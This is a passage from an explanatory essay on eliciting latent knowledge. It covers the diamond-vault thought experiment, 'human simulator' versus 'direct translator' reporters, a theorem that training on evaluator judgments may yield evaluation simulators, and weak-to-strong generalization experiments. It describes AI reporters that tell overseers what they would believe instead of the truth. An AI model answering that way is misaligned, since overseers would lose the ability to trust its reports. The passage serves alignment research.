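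The hidden screen shows a gap in that intuition. A net can predict footage well while corresponding only to the parts of reality that affect the footage. Once a flawless screen is up, the predictor needs s and e to forecast the picture, but it doesn't need x, because the diamond's position behind the screen doesn't affect the picture. A leaner predictor could drop x at that point. Its variables would still determine whether the camera is showing the real room, but not where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues allow for this in their criteria for saying that a model knows something. Among other things, the fact must have observable effects and must matter to the model's performance on its training objective.

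### The mismatch in symbols

A little notation makes the two reporters easier to compare. Let S be the set of courses of events as the human conceives of them, P the human's probabilities over S, and O(s) the footage that a course of events s would produce. The AI has its own S′, P′ and O′. Both sides see the same footage, ω. A function called Answer takes a question q and a set of beliefs about S and returns a reply. The human simulator computes

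HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The direct translator needs one more ingredient, a map c from S′ to S. It reasons in the AI's model first and translates afterwards:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The human simulator also links the two ontologies, but by a detour. It takes the AI's s′, generates the footage, and works out which human s would explain that footage:

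c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

On an ordinary day, c and c* agree. With a hidden screen, c gives "stolen, behind a screen", while c* puts nearly all its probability on "in the vault".

The notation also shows how long a description each reporter needs. Both need the AI's model and the Answer function. The human simulator also needs P and O, which describe how people think and stay the same size however capable the AI becomes. The direct translator instead needs c, which may get longer as the AI's model grows. If training favours the shorter description, it could favour the human simulator for the systems that people most need to question. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor models rigid bodies, the translation is fairly short, but it may lengthen if the predictor models molecules, then atoms, then fields. They note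 that the example isn't realistic and that physics must have a lowest level.

### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

The two reporters give the same answers in training, so developers could try to distinguish them by the computation each performs. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing computation time, which would favor the direct translator because it can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to start again from the footage. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up the relevant ones could take more computation than a human-sized inference. They find this counterexample much less decisive than the earlier ones and leave open whether a clever dataset could overcome it.

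"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalizing the reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the theft before the footage, so the penalty is meant to favor a reporter that reads about the theft itself. This fails if a robber first rigs the camera flawlessly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. It is then certain that people will believe the diamond is safe before the theft is settled. A reporter that stops once it can establish what people will believe therefore gets the smaller penalty, even though it gives the wrong answer.

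Consistency seems a more natural test. Developers could compare a reporter's answers across many nearly identical cases and penalise jumps. If the screen slips by a centimetre and its edge comes into view, the human simulator's answer changes from "yes" to "no" although the diamond hasn't moved, while the direct translator's answer stays the same. But a reporter might learn to keep its false answers consistent with each other, at least as far as people can check. Measuring how similar the cases are inside the predictor would be a stricter check, but it requires knowing which of the predictor's variables correspond to small changes in the world, which nobody knows.

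Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50 percent.

### When the translation is long or missing

If c exists but is very long, the predictor contains the answer, but training may fail to extract it. People also couldn't check a candidate for c by reading it, so they would have to judge it by its answers, and the human simulator's answers look right to them by construction.

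If there is no such function, it is unclear what a true answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that tracks viruses but whose overseers think flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was present. The best answer may be "yes", since the pattern they use the word for has a real cause. If a poisoner had used the guest list to choose victims, the answer should be "no". But the boundary between such cases is fuzzy, and Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer here as a clear failure of a training method.

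That is a reasonable way to keep research focused on clear failures, but it would be less reassuring if the concepts overseers rely on, such as whether people still control a system, turned out to be flawed in the way the concept of miasma was.

Many mismatches are less serious. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting object called a chair. It should still say "yes" when asked whether this is the chair somebody sat on a minute ago, because in the human model the chair's persistence explains why it looks the same. If somebody has swapped the chair for a replica, that explanation is false. Christiano and colleagues care mainly about whether the familiar causal explanation for an observation still holds, and one can often settle that without a perfect definition of "same chair".

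"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" aims for what it calls narrow elicitation, which means true answers to questions the asker already understands. Concepts that people lack fall outside this goal, and the paper accepts that a reporter may describe anything beyond human understanding as chance. Suppose tiny machines sit among Bob's neurons. If they nudge him to say "7" when he picks a number from 1 to 10, the reporter may call his choice random. But if they have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they produce "Paris" when somebody asks him for the capital of France, the reporter must not say that he answered from what he learned in school.

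The case for tolerating this gap is that an event nobody can conceive of does harm only through effects that people can conceive of and ask about. If the machines tilted millions of choices toward one company's products, each choice would look random but the total would not, and somebody could ask whether the total was an accident. Christiano and colleagues also hope that if AI systems keep people safe in the meantime, wiser future people can handle the harder questions.

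This argument reduces the damage that untranslatable concepts can do, but it relies more heavily on c. Somebody has to think of asking about the total, and the answer has to be true. The overseer can therefore do without explanations of strange concepts only if the translation of ordinary ones is reliable.

### A linear translation

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* uses a linear map Ψ for a different purpose, which is to learn what people value from their feedback even when they misjudge what an AI did. As before, λ lists the true feature strengths in the human ontology, here for a course of events ξ. R lists how much the person likes each feature, so the value of ξ is the weighted sum ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩. But the person sees only an observation o and believes the feature strengths are ε(o), so their feedback is ⟨ε(o), R⟩. In the terms used above, λ is roughly what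 a direct translator would report, and ε is roughly what a human simulator would report.

One of the paper's examples uses four features of computer code: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. A program's true feature strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the evaluator overlooks the vulnerability and believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator never notices a vulnerability in any program, their ratings are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including approval.

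Suppose a second program has the same features, but this time the evaluator notices the vulnerability. If they rate the first program 1 and the second −4, for example, a vulnerability must be worth −5 to them. Their mistake about the first program does no harm as long as whoever interprets the ratings knows what they believed about each program.

Nobody can write down λ and ε for a real person, so the paper proposes using a large pretrained model's internal activations, λ̂, in place of the human ontology, and a model's estimate, ε̂, in place of the human's beliefs. It proves that these substitutes can express everything the true human model can if there is a single Ψ that turns λ̂ into λ and ε̂ into ε. If the feedback also leaves no ambiguity within this larger model, developers can recover the person's values without finding Ψ.

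Linearity is a substantial restriction. If the model has a variable for each location that equals 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, then "in the vault" is linear, because one can add up the variables for locations inside the vault. But Christiano and colleagues mention a translator that tests whether two of the predictor's variables are equal. For variables a and b that are 0 or 1, equality is

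1 − a − b + 2ab,

and no linear map can supply the product ab unless the network has already computed it.

In support of Ψ, the paper cites sparse autoencoders and other work that finds human concepts along straight directions in activations. This is evidence that many human concepts are close to linear in models trained on human text, but it doesn't show that every feature people value is an exact linear function of the activations. The paper adds that people care whether mathematical claims are true, so the activations would have to encode whether the unproved Riemann hypothesis is true. Only a vastly superhuman model could meet that condition, and its ontology might be much further from ours than those of the models in the cited experiments.

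### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about the choice between the two reporters. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. The agent receives a question about a variable Y and gives an answer D. An evaluator forms its best guess E about Y from what it can observe, and the agent earns 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. A distribution is one way the environment can behave, for instance with or without hidden screens, and developers can train only on some set 𝒮 of distributions.

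An agent is robustly capable on 𝒮 if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every distribution in 𝒮. It is honest if it always gives the value of Y that it considers most probable. An evaluation simulator, such as the human simulator, instead gives the evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues also prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the true ones, so it is sensible to try rewarding true answers.

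The theorem has four conditions:

- The training reward is the evaluator's best-guess judgment.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on any distribution in 𝒮.
- It does make mistakes on some distribution outside 𝒮.
- The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents on 𝒮, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

It follows that the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

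To prove it, Friedl and colleagues compare two reward functions. U gives 1 when D is the most probable value of Y given the agent's information, and Ũ gives 1 when D = E. The evaluator is always right on 𝒮, so the two functions have the same optimal policies there. An agent that maximises Ũ everywhere is therefore robustly capable on 𝒮, and the strategy may produce it. On a distribution where the evaluator goes wrong, there is a question whose most probable answer is y*, but the evaluator answers y_E. The agent also answers y_E, which scores 1 under Ũ and 0 under U. In the table, 𝒮 is the first three rows, and the hidden screen is the distribution outside it.

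A companion theorem covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth, as with the 40 mislabelled clips. When evaluators make such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, at least in almost all environments where the agent's answer affects only its reward. Random slips that nobody could predict need not have this effect.

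The proof is short because the indifference condition assumes that training might return any agent with a perfect score. If an evaluation simulator is among those agents, the conclusion follows immediately. The theorem is still useful because it makes clear that correct labels alone can't rule out the simulator while there are cases the evaluator can't judge. But it doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator, so a training method that produced the direct translator 999 times in 1,000 would be consistent with it. Gradient descent probably reaches some of the networks with perfect scores more often than others, and nobody has shown which reporter this favours.

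The theorem also mostly does not apply to methods that use a model's internals. Friedl and colleagues limit their main result to feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and they list feedback from interpretability methods as future work. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues consider would break indifference because they depend on how a reporter computes its answer. A reward for agreeing with whatever activations track x would also break it, but developers would first have to find those activations without any labels from hidden screens. That task is related to the one researchers attempted in experiments on unsupervised elicitation, and it raises the problem of ontology identification again.

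### Questions about a variable with no name

In Friedl and colleagues' formalism, both sides share a unique name for every variable, and the possible questions are the list of these names, so the agent never has to work out what a question refers to. In the earlier notation, c has no effect. The theorem therefore covers an owner who lacks a fact, such as the value of x, but not one who lacks a concept.

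If an agent acts on a concept that has no name on the list, no question can refer to that concept, so the agent could answer every possible question honestly and never mention it. The definition of honesty also doesn't cover an agent whose model contains no Y, the case that Friedl and colleagues leave open.

One could repair the definition by supplying the map c and calling an answer honest if it gives the most probable value after translation. The argument for the theorem would still seem to work, but there would be more ways to fail, because many maps can agree with c on every training case. In the table, x is always 4 or 35 during training. A reporter that takes "in the vault" to mean 0 ≤ x ≤ 20 answers all 1,000 questions correctly and also handles the hidden screen correctly. It answers from the diamond's actual position, so it isn't a human simulator. But when a thief's van is parked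 at x = 15 with the diamond inside, it tells the owners that the diamond is in the vault.

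## Why models trained on human text may be unable to show either failure

The reporter that put the edge of the vault at 20 metres answered every training question correctly, because no training case had a van parked at x = 15. Experiments on today's language models may have a similar but much larger gap in what they test. Researchers can probe and question such a model and find familiar concepts and true answers. Those findings could be correct, and researchers could still learn little from them about a system with concepts no human has.

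Two separate arguments lead to this conclusion. The training argument is that a model that learned by predicting human writing may not contain the concepts that would cause trouble. The scoring argument is that somebody has to mark the test, and people can write correct answers only in terms of concepts they have. The training argument could stop applying if developers change how they train models, but the scoring argument applies to any model, wherever its concepts came from.

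An older, more general worry is that present systems may not be advanced enough to show the behaviour researchers want to study. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for a broad audience, calls this the "lab mice problem", because experimenting on such systems is like studying human medicine only in mice. Jan Leike, a co-author of the weak-supervision experiments described below, makes a related point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. More capable models will remove this worry, but the training argument may still apply, because a model could be far better than people at many tasks and still do them with concepts it learned from people.

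### What a text predictor learns about trees

Leo Gao, another of those co-authors, gives the clearest example of how human text shapes a model's concepts, in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*. People decide whether an object is a tree by following some procedure that turns what they see into a verdict. Let J(o) be their verdict on an object o, and T(o) be whether o is actually a tree. For a good enough fake, J(o) is "tree" but T(o) is "not a tree". Gao suggests that T might be the verdict people would reach if they kept refining their idea of a tree, for instance by studying biology. He adds that this process might never settle, or might settle on something other than what is "actually" a tree.

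A model that predicts what people write needs J. Someone fooled by a convincing fake will write about a lovely tree, and a model that relied on T would predict the wrong words. Training therefore favours representing accurately how people judge trees, including their mistakes. It gives much less reason to represent T separately, because a fake that nobody discovers makes no difference to the text. It presumably gives some reason, since people occasionally find out that a tree was plastic and write about it.

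One reader objected that future models will learn in real environments from rewards given by a person, and that a model rewarded for cutting down a tree would have to learn which things really are trees. Gao replied that the rewards still depend on the same human procedure. Somebody could replace the tree with a papier-mâché one, and the person giving the rewards would not notice.

Gao uses this example to argue against the hope that a superhuman model will be safe as long as human concepts exist somewhere inside it, but the example also matters for testing. J is a human concept, so researchers who look for "tree" in a text-trained model will probably find it, with roughly the meaning they give the word. If they ask the model about a particular tree, it will usually answer as they would. Both assumptions appear to hold, but only because training fitted the model's ontology to ours. A system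 that learned about plants from satellite measurements, for example, might sort them in a way that matches neither J nor T, and researchers would not have learned of this possibility from the experiment on the text-trained model.

### Pretraining leakage and imitation saliency

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones to simulate people supervising superhuman systems. They acknowledge two ways in which this may be easier than the real problem, which they call pretraining leakage and imitation saliency.

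Pretraining leakage means that the strong model has, in effect, already been trained on examples of people doing the task well. One of the datasets consists of simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues think similar questions very likely appear in some form in the pretraining text. The weak labels then only have to bring out an ability the model learned from human examples. A superhuman ability might have no such examples behind it. The model might have learned it through reinforcement learning, for instance, and Burns and colleagues expect such abilities to be harder to elicit.

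Salience is how readily a model picks out a concept when little supervision points to it. Imitation saliency is how easily a model learns to copy its supervisor. A future model trained on human data will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people then train it on their own labels, it may just learn to reproduce their judgments and so become a human simulator. The strong models in these experiments had no comparable training in predicting what a small model would say, so they had less opportunity to fail this way. Burns and colleagues report signs that larger models may even be worse at imitating a weak supervisor's errors.

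Leakage and a lack of imitation saliency could both make the results look better than they should, because leakage makes the right answer too easy to find and a lack of imitation saliency makes the wrong one too hard to find. Leakage gets worse as a model sees more human examples, but imitation should be easier to study in a model that has read a great deal of human text, provided that the labels come from people. For example, an experimenter who knows which trees are plastic could train a model on labels from people who don't know, and see whether it learns J or T.

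Present models can therefore show a failure of elicitation that arises because the people writing the labels lack a fact, but they may be unable to show one that arises because the model's concepts don't match ours.

Burns and colleagues tested one model that had learned from images without classification labels, and it still did much better than its weak supervisor. This is some evidence that leakage doesn't explain everything. But they could measure the improvement only because they had correct labels, in categories that people had chosen.

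### Who writes the answer key

A question-answering test compares the model's answers a₁, …, aₙ with a key y₁, …, yₙ, and the score is the share that match:

score = (1/n) · (number of i for which aᵢ = yᵢ).

An answer key written by people can contain only distinctions they already make. Gao makes the same point about facts, saying that a predictor may learn some that people could not label for training. Burns and colleagues concede in a footnote that correct labels won't exist for tasks people can't evaluate. They used correct labels to score their methods many times during development, although they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of those checks. Developers of a superhuman system would have no comparable labels for the questions that worry them most.

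The scoring argument poses the greatest problem for the interpretability assumption. When a concept is unfamiliar, researchers have no concept of their own to check its label against, so they can easily miss a label that is plausible but wrong.

The elicitation assumption is easier to test because it concerns human questions. People know what "in the vault" means, and an experimenter who moved the diamond herself knows where it is, whatever the camera shows. She can therefore write a correct answer key for any trick that people can stage, but not for a trick that relies on physics nobody knows, or for a question like the one about miasma, where the human concept itself is faulty.

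The scoring argument doesn't cover every case, because some answers can be checked without an answer key written by people. A chess game has a result, a laboratory assay gives a reading, and a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof. These outcomes show whether the model was right, even if no person has the concept it used.

Suppose a model picks 20 compounds from several thousand, and 14 of them bind to a target protein. When chemists pick 20 themselves, 3 bind. Researchers then delete one unlabelled structure from the network, and only 4 of the model's next 20 picks bind. If deleting other structures of the same size has no such effect, the researchers have good evidence that this one carries information about binding, even if they have no idea what it distinguishes.

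The assay can't show whether an explanation of the structure is correct. A chemist might propose that it tracks how flexible one part of the molecule is, but the 14 successes would be compatible with many other proposals too. Researchers could teach the chemist's concept to other people and test whether they can predict when the structure is active, much as Kim and colleagues suggest for agentic interpretability. The predictions would be scored against the structure's actual activity in the network. A high score would show that people had learned something close to the model's concept, but a low score would be as ambiguous as a failed label.

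Many of the questions an overseer has to answer also have no outcome to check against. Burns and colleagues imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Tests can show whether the program runs and gives the right output. It is harder to measure whether the program does what the user intended and whether it is safe to run, and running it to find out could cause the harm the overseer is trying to prevent.

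### What a pass is worth

Suppose a researcher is 50 percent confident that one of the two assumptions holds for superhuman systems. She tests a present model, and thinks it would pass with probability 0.95 if the assumption is true. How much a pass should move her depends on how likely the model was to pass anyway if the assumption is false. If that probability is 0.90, her new credence is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

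She has run an entire experiment, got the result she hoped for, and moved by about one percentage point. If the probability of passing under a false assumption were 0.20 instead, the same pass would move her to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20) ≈ 0.83.

These probabilities are only illustrations, but the training argument explains why the true figure might be closer to 0.90 than to 0.20. Consider the case in which the assumption is false for superhuman systems. A present model might still contain none of the concepts that cause the trouble, and would then pass 95 percent of the time, just as if the assumption were true. Or it might contain some, and pass only 20 percent of the time. If the researcher thinks there are 14 chances in 15 that text-trained models contain none, the overall probability of a pass is

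(14/15 × 0.95) + (1/15 × 0.20) = 0.90.

She would learn more from a failure. Even on the weak test, a failure is twice as likely if the assumption is false (0.10) as if it is true (0.05), so it would lower her confidence in the assumption from 50 percent to 33 percent. Tests on present models are therefore worth running, as long as a pass is not given the same weight as a failure.

Running a weak test on many models doesn't give independent results if the models share the reason for passing. If one text-trained model lacks the troublesome concepts because it learned from human writing, the others probably lack them too. In that case, a researcher who saw fifty models pass couldn't multiply the ratio 0.95/0.90 by itself fifty times and claim to be about 94 percent confident, because that calculation assumes independent results.

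The extreme case is easy to calculate. Suppose that either all fifty models contain such concepts or none do, again with 14 chances in 15 that none do. If the assumption is false, the probability that n models all pass is

(14/15 × 0.95ⁿ) + (1/15 × 0.20ⁿ),

compared with 0.95ⁿ if it is true. As n grows, the term with 0.20ⁿ becomes negligible, and the ratio between the two probabilities approaches 15/14. The researcher's credence can then never rise above 15/29, which is about 52 percent. The first few passes make it very likely that these models contain no troublesome concepts, and after that she learns almost nothing from another pass.

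Real models fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme. The models Burns and colleagues tested span seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, so they are useful for studying the effect of scale. But they share a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so their success at many sizes is much weaker evidence about models that get their concepts from a different source. Models from different companies vary more, although they also learned largely from human text. One success by a model with a different kind of training could easily provide more evidence than fifty more successes by similar models.

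The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* asks whether researchers have dealt with each of the original reasons to expect difficulty, found that it wasn't a problem, or not encountered it yet. A long run of passes at the 0.90 rate can't establish whether a problem doesn't exist or present models are unable to show it.

### Models that already predict text better than people

The figure of 1 in 15 may be much too low. Language models are superhuman at the task they are pretrained on, so they might already use concepts that people lack.

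Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tested this directly with a game in which players worked through a random passage of web text and guessed each token before seeing it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29 percent right. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 56 percent right on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, a tiny model by present standards, beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

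Part of the gap comes from the way models divide text, because players weren't used to guessing fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens, the gap shrank considerably, though they couldn't say how much of this was due to unfamiliar fragments. The filter also removed many rare names, which models are better at predicting.

A second experiment compared how well people and models judge probabilities. Players saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one generated by the small model GPT-2-small, and chose one of eleven probabilities for each pair. The researchers used these answers to estimate human perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a predictor is choosing between. By this estimate, people did worse than GPT-2-small. The estimate is less reliable than the guessing game's result, because some players found the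 scoring hard to understand and people are often bad at giving calibrated probabilities.

There are good reasons to think token prediction could produce unfamiliar concepts. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a person writing coherent text needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread probability over all the plausible ones. The predictor therefore benefits from features that don't affect whether a person finds the text coherent. Gao calls token prediction a "non-human task". In one common tokenization scheme, the word "tree" has four unrelated token numbers, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space precedes it, while its different meanings share the same tokens. Much of the training text, such as log files, wasn't written by people.

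Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* adds that some human text records things no human could have predicted. A list might give the product of two large primes and then the primes themselves. To predict the primes, a model would have to factor the product, although whoever wrote the list only had to multiply. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in the laboratory, so the next token depends on the world as well as on the writer. Several commenters rejected Yudkowsky's further claim that the training task is harder than being a human, but accepted that the task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability. A model may still not learn everything that training rewards, and Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models won't factor products of large primes.

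None of this shows that the better predictions depend on new concepts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cautions that the comparison may partly reflect how much more general knowledge a language model can store. A model that has stored the name of a small town's deputy mayor will complete a sentence that most people can't, but "deputy mayor" is an ordinary concept. Better memory, better calibration and long exposure to tokens could account for much of the gap between 29 and 56 percent, and nobody has measured how much they leave unexplained.

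Suppose the objection is at least partly right, and the researcher decides that, if the assumption is false, present models have an even chance of containing troublesome concepts. The probability of a pass in that case would fall from 0.90 to 0.575, and one pass would raise her credence in the assumption from 50 to 62 percent. But superhuman prediction alone doesn't justify an even chance. A concept can be unfamiliar without being troublesome, and many that help predict tokens may be simple regularities of spelling or formatting that people could learn quickly.

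Such concepts would still be useful for testing the interpretability assumption, because people's guesses about the next token can be checked against the text. Researchers could find a structure that improves the model's predictions but has no convincing label, teach people what it seems to track, and see whether those people then guess more tokens correctly. With as many guesses as in the first experiment, the sampling error on a score of 29 percent would be only about a third of a percentage point if the guesses were independent, so even a modest improvement might be detectable. Success would show that people can learn some of a model's unfamiliar concepts. It would not show whether they could learn the ones behind a superhuman plan, which may be much more complicated and could not be checked against a next token.

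Superhuman token prediction is a weaker test of the elicitation assumption. Unfamiliar concepts add to a model's ontology without removing the human ones. People often write about vaults, thieves and trees, so a better text predictor still has to represent how people use those concepts. The function from the model's variables to ours may therefore stay fairly simple, at least for cases that people describe correctly. The elicitation assumption is more likely to fail when a model can do its task well without representing human concepts at all, and predicting human text is one of the tasks least likely to produce such a model.

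## Experiments that put a weaker supervisor in the place of humans

People cannot write an answer key for questions that only a superhuman system can answer, so researchers weaken the supervisor instead. They choose questions they know the answers to and have a small model or a poorly informed person, who often gets those questions wrong, supervise a stronger model. They then measure how much of the strong model's knowledge this supervision still elicits. The design works only if the strong model has something that the supervisor lacks and the experimenter can check, so someone involved already has the concept being tested.

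### Performance gap recovered

The best-known design is weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues set up in three steps. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels, which makes it the weak supervisor, and collect its predictions on examples it has not seen. They fine-tune a much stronger pretrained model, the student, on those predictions, mistakes included. Then they fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. If the supervisor, the student and this last model score w, s and c on the same test, the performance gap recovered is

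PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the supervisor's mistakes cost the student nothing.

Their experiment with images makes a convenient example. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled 40,000 photographs. The student was a linear probe on the frozen activations of DINO ViT-B/8, a newer network that had learned from images alone, without labels of any kind. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct labels 74.9 percent, so

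PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 0.415.

When the student was a weaker DINO network, it reached only 60.7 percent, but its ceiling was 63.7 percent, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8 percent. PGR measures how close a student came to its own ceiling, so a student with a higher PGR may still give more wrong answers.

The image experiment is also the closest of these to the problem of mismatched ontologies, because DINO was trained without text or labels. A linear function of its activations still identified the right category about three times in four. This is evidence that many human categories can be computed from the activations of a network trained without them. But people took the photographs, and they tend to photograph things they have words for. The categories are also kinds of visible object, which are probably much easier to recover than whether a plan is safe.

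### Results on text, chess and human preferences

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on language models from the GPT-4 family, using three kinds of task. In the first, the models answered yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the second, they had to find the best first move in chess puzzles. In the third, they predicted which of two chatbot responses people had preferred, using data used in training ChatGPT.

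Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20 percent even with very weak supervisors and was often above 50 percent for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors and could pass 40 percent when the two models were close in size. On the preference data, it was usually about 10 percent. Predicting preferences is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants, so the weakest result matters most in practice. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

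Some simple changes helped, although none of them worked on every task. The largest gain came from an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The term rewards the student for being confident in its own answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_weak) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes", f_weak is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch came out as "yes", which suited datasets they had balanced beforehand. An overseer looking for rare sabotage would have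 to estimate the fraction of "yes" answers, though in most of these experiments the balancing made little difference.

### Students that fail to copy

The gains from training on wrong labels depend on the student failing to learn the weak supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake and have a PGR of zero.

Burns and colleagues observed this failure during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference data often rose at first, then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR. But the researchers needed correct labels to identify that point, and an overseer would not have them.

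The researchers also varied how easy the supervisor's mistakes were to copy. In one experiment on science questions, both supervisor and student were linear probes on the same model's activations. The supervisor received only the first k numbers of each activation vector, while the student received all of them. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor exactly, and it was hardly any more accurate. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels flipped at random until they were wrong as often as the supervisor's, the student was much more accurate than its labels, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

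In the most extreme version, the researchers followed each question in the prompt with a sentence giving the weak model's answer and asking whether the student agreed. Average PGR fell from around 20 percent to 0.2 percent with ordinary fine-tuning, and from around 80 percent to 4.6 percent with the confidence loss.

Human overseers' mistakes are unlikely to be random, and a superhuman model may find them much easier to copy. This is the worry about imitation saliency. The 0.2 percent figure shows how much the headline results depend on students being bad at copying their supervisor, but it is not a forecast, because no real system will have its overseer's verdict printed in every question.

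### A probe before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues used probes to ask how directly the strong model's final activations encode the right answers. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels was 72 percent accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and only afterwards trained a probe on correct ones. This probe was 78 percent accurate, which closes

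(78 − 72) / (82 − 72) = 60 percent

of the gap. Training on flawed answers had made the correct answers easier to read off.

The difference between 72 and 82 percent matters for the linear translation Ψ discussed earlier. Even in a model trained on human text, and for questions people wrote, a linear function of the final activations did not recover everything that fine-tuning could bring out. The researchers looked only at the last layer, and an earlier one might have done better. The improvement to 78 percent is encouraging, but finding the right direction still required someone to supply correct labels.

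In an appendix, Burns and colleagues list the assumptions behind any plan to align a superhuman model this way. One is that the model has a concept such as honesty, which applies to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands, and which is natural enough to the model for developers to elicit. This is nearly the same as the elicitation assumption. Burns and colleagues say they take it for granted in their experiments, so a high PGR cannot be evidence for it.

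### What pretraining contributes

Later theory has mostly confirmed that a student gains by failing to fit its supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews several such results, including work in which the gain correlates with the misfit between the two models. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) proves, for one family of loss functions, that the student's performance is limited by the quality of the weak supervisor and the disagreement between the two models. Methods have improved, but *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that a non-trivial gap remains, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes existing approaches as still far from recovering what strong models can do.

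None of that explains why a strong model already has the right answer available. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation in pretraining. They took 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B from successive points in pretraining. A smaller model then taught each version two tasks, judging which of two responses was more helpful and judging which was more harmless.

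Students taken from the earliest stages, such as the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. Later versions did better, until the improvement levelled off and results fluctuated randomly. Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes for the same distinctions, and the probes' accuracy predicted the students' success better than the models' pretraining loss did. For Pythia on harmlessness, a linear fit to probe accuracy accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the students' results (R² ≈ 0.90). Part of this correlation is expected, because the students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen network.

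Their mathematical model says more about unfamiliar ontologies than the experiments do. It treats the wanted concept as a direction v* in the space of inputs and represents pretraining as finding the most prominent direction v in the data. How well the two line up is

ρ = |v · v*|,

which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For a concept that is hard enough, a student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful, even from correct labels. If ρ is above a threshold (and the supervisor is good enough), the student starts close enough to v* for training to pull it closer, until the supervisor's systematic errors stop it.

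This suggests that elicitation could fail in a superhuman system if the system's training made other distinctions prominent and left the human concept at a low ρ, because weak labels would then not be enough to find the concept. The theoretical model cannot predict whether that will happen. It is also very simplified, since it reduces pretraining to finding one direction, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work obtains weak-to-strong gains without any pretraining.

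*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires less of the supervisor. The weak model critiques the strong model's answer, and the strong model then learns to give the improved answer without seeing the critique. This raised performance on reasoning and alignment benchmarks, and even general suggestions for revision could help. The approach might suit an overseer who can tell that something is wrong but lacks the concept that explains it. However, the paper finds that the quality of the critiques is central and requires that they not mislead. A critic who lacks the relevant concept may be unable to meet that requirement.

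### Sandwiching

Burns and colleagues compare their design with sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the weak supervisors are people who know less than the model about a subject. For example, non-experts try to get good medical answers from the model, and doctors who took no part then grade the answers.

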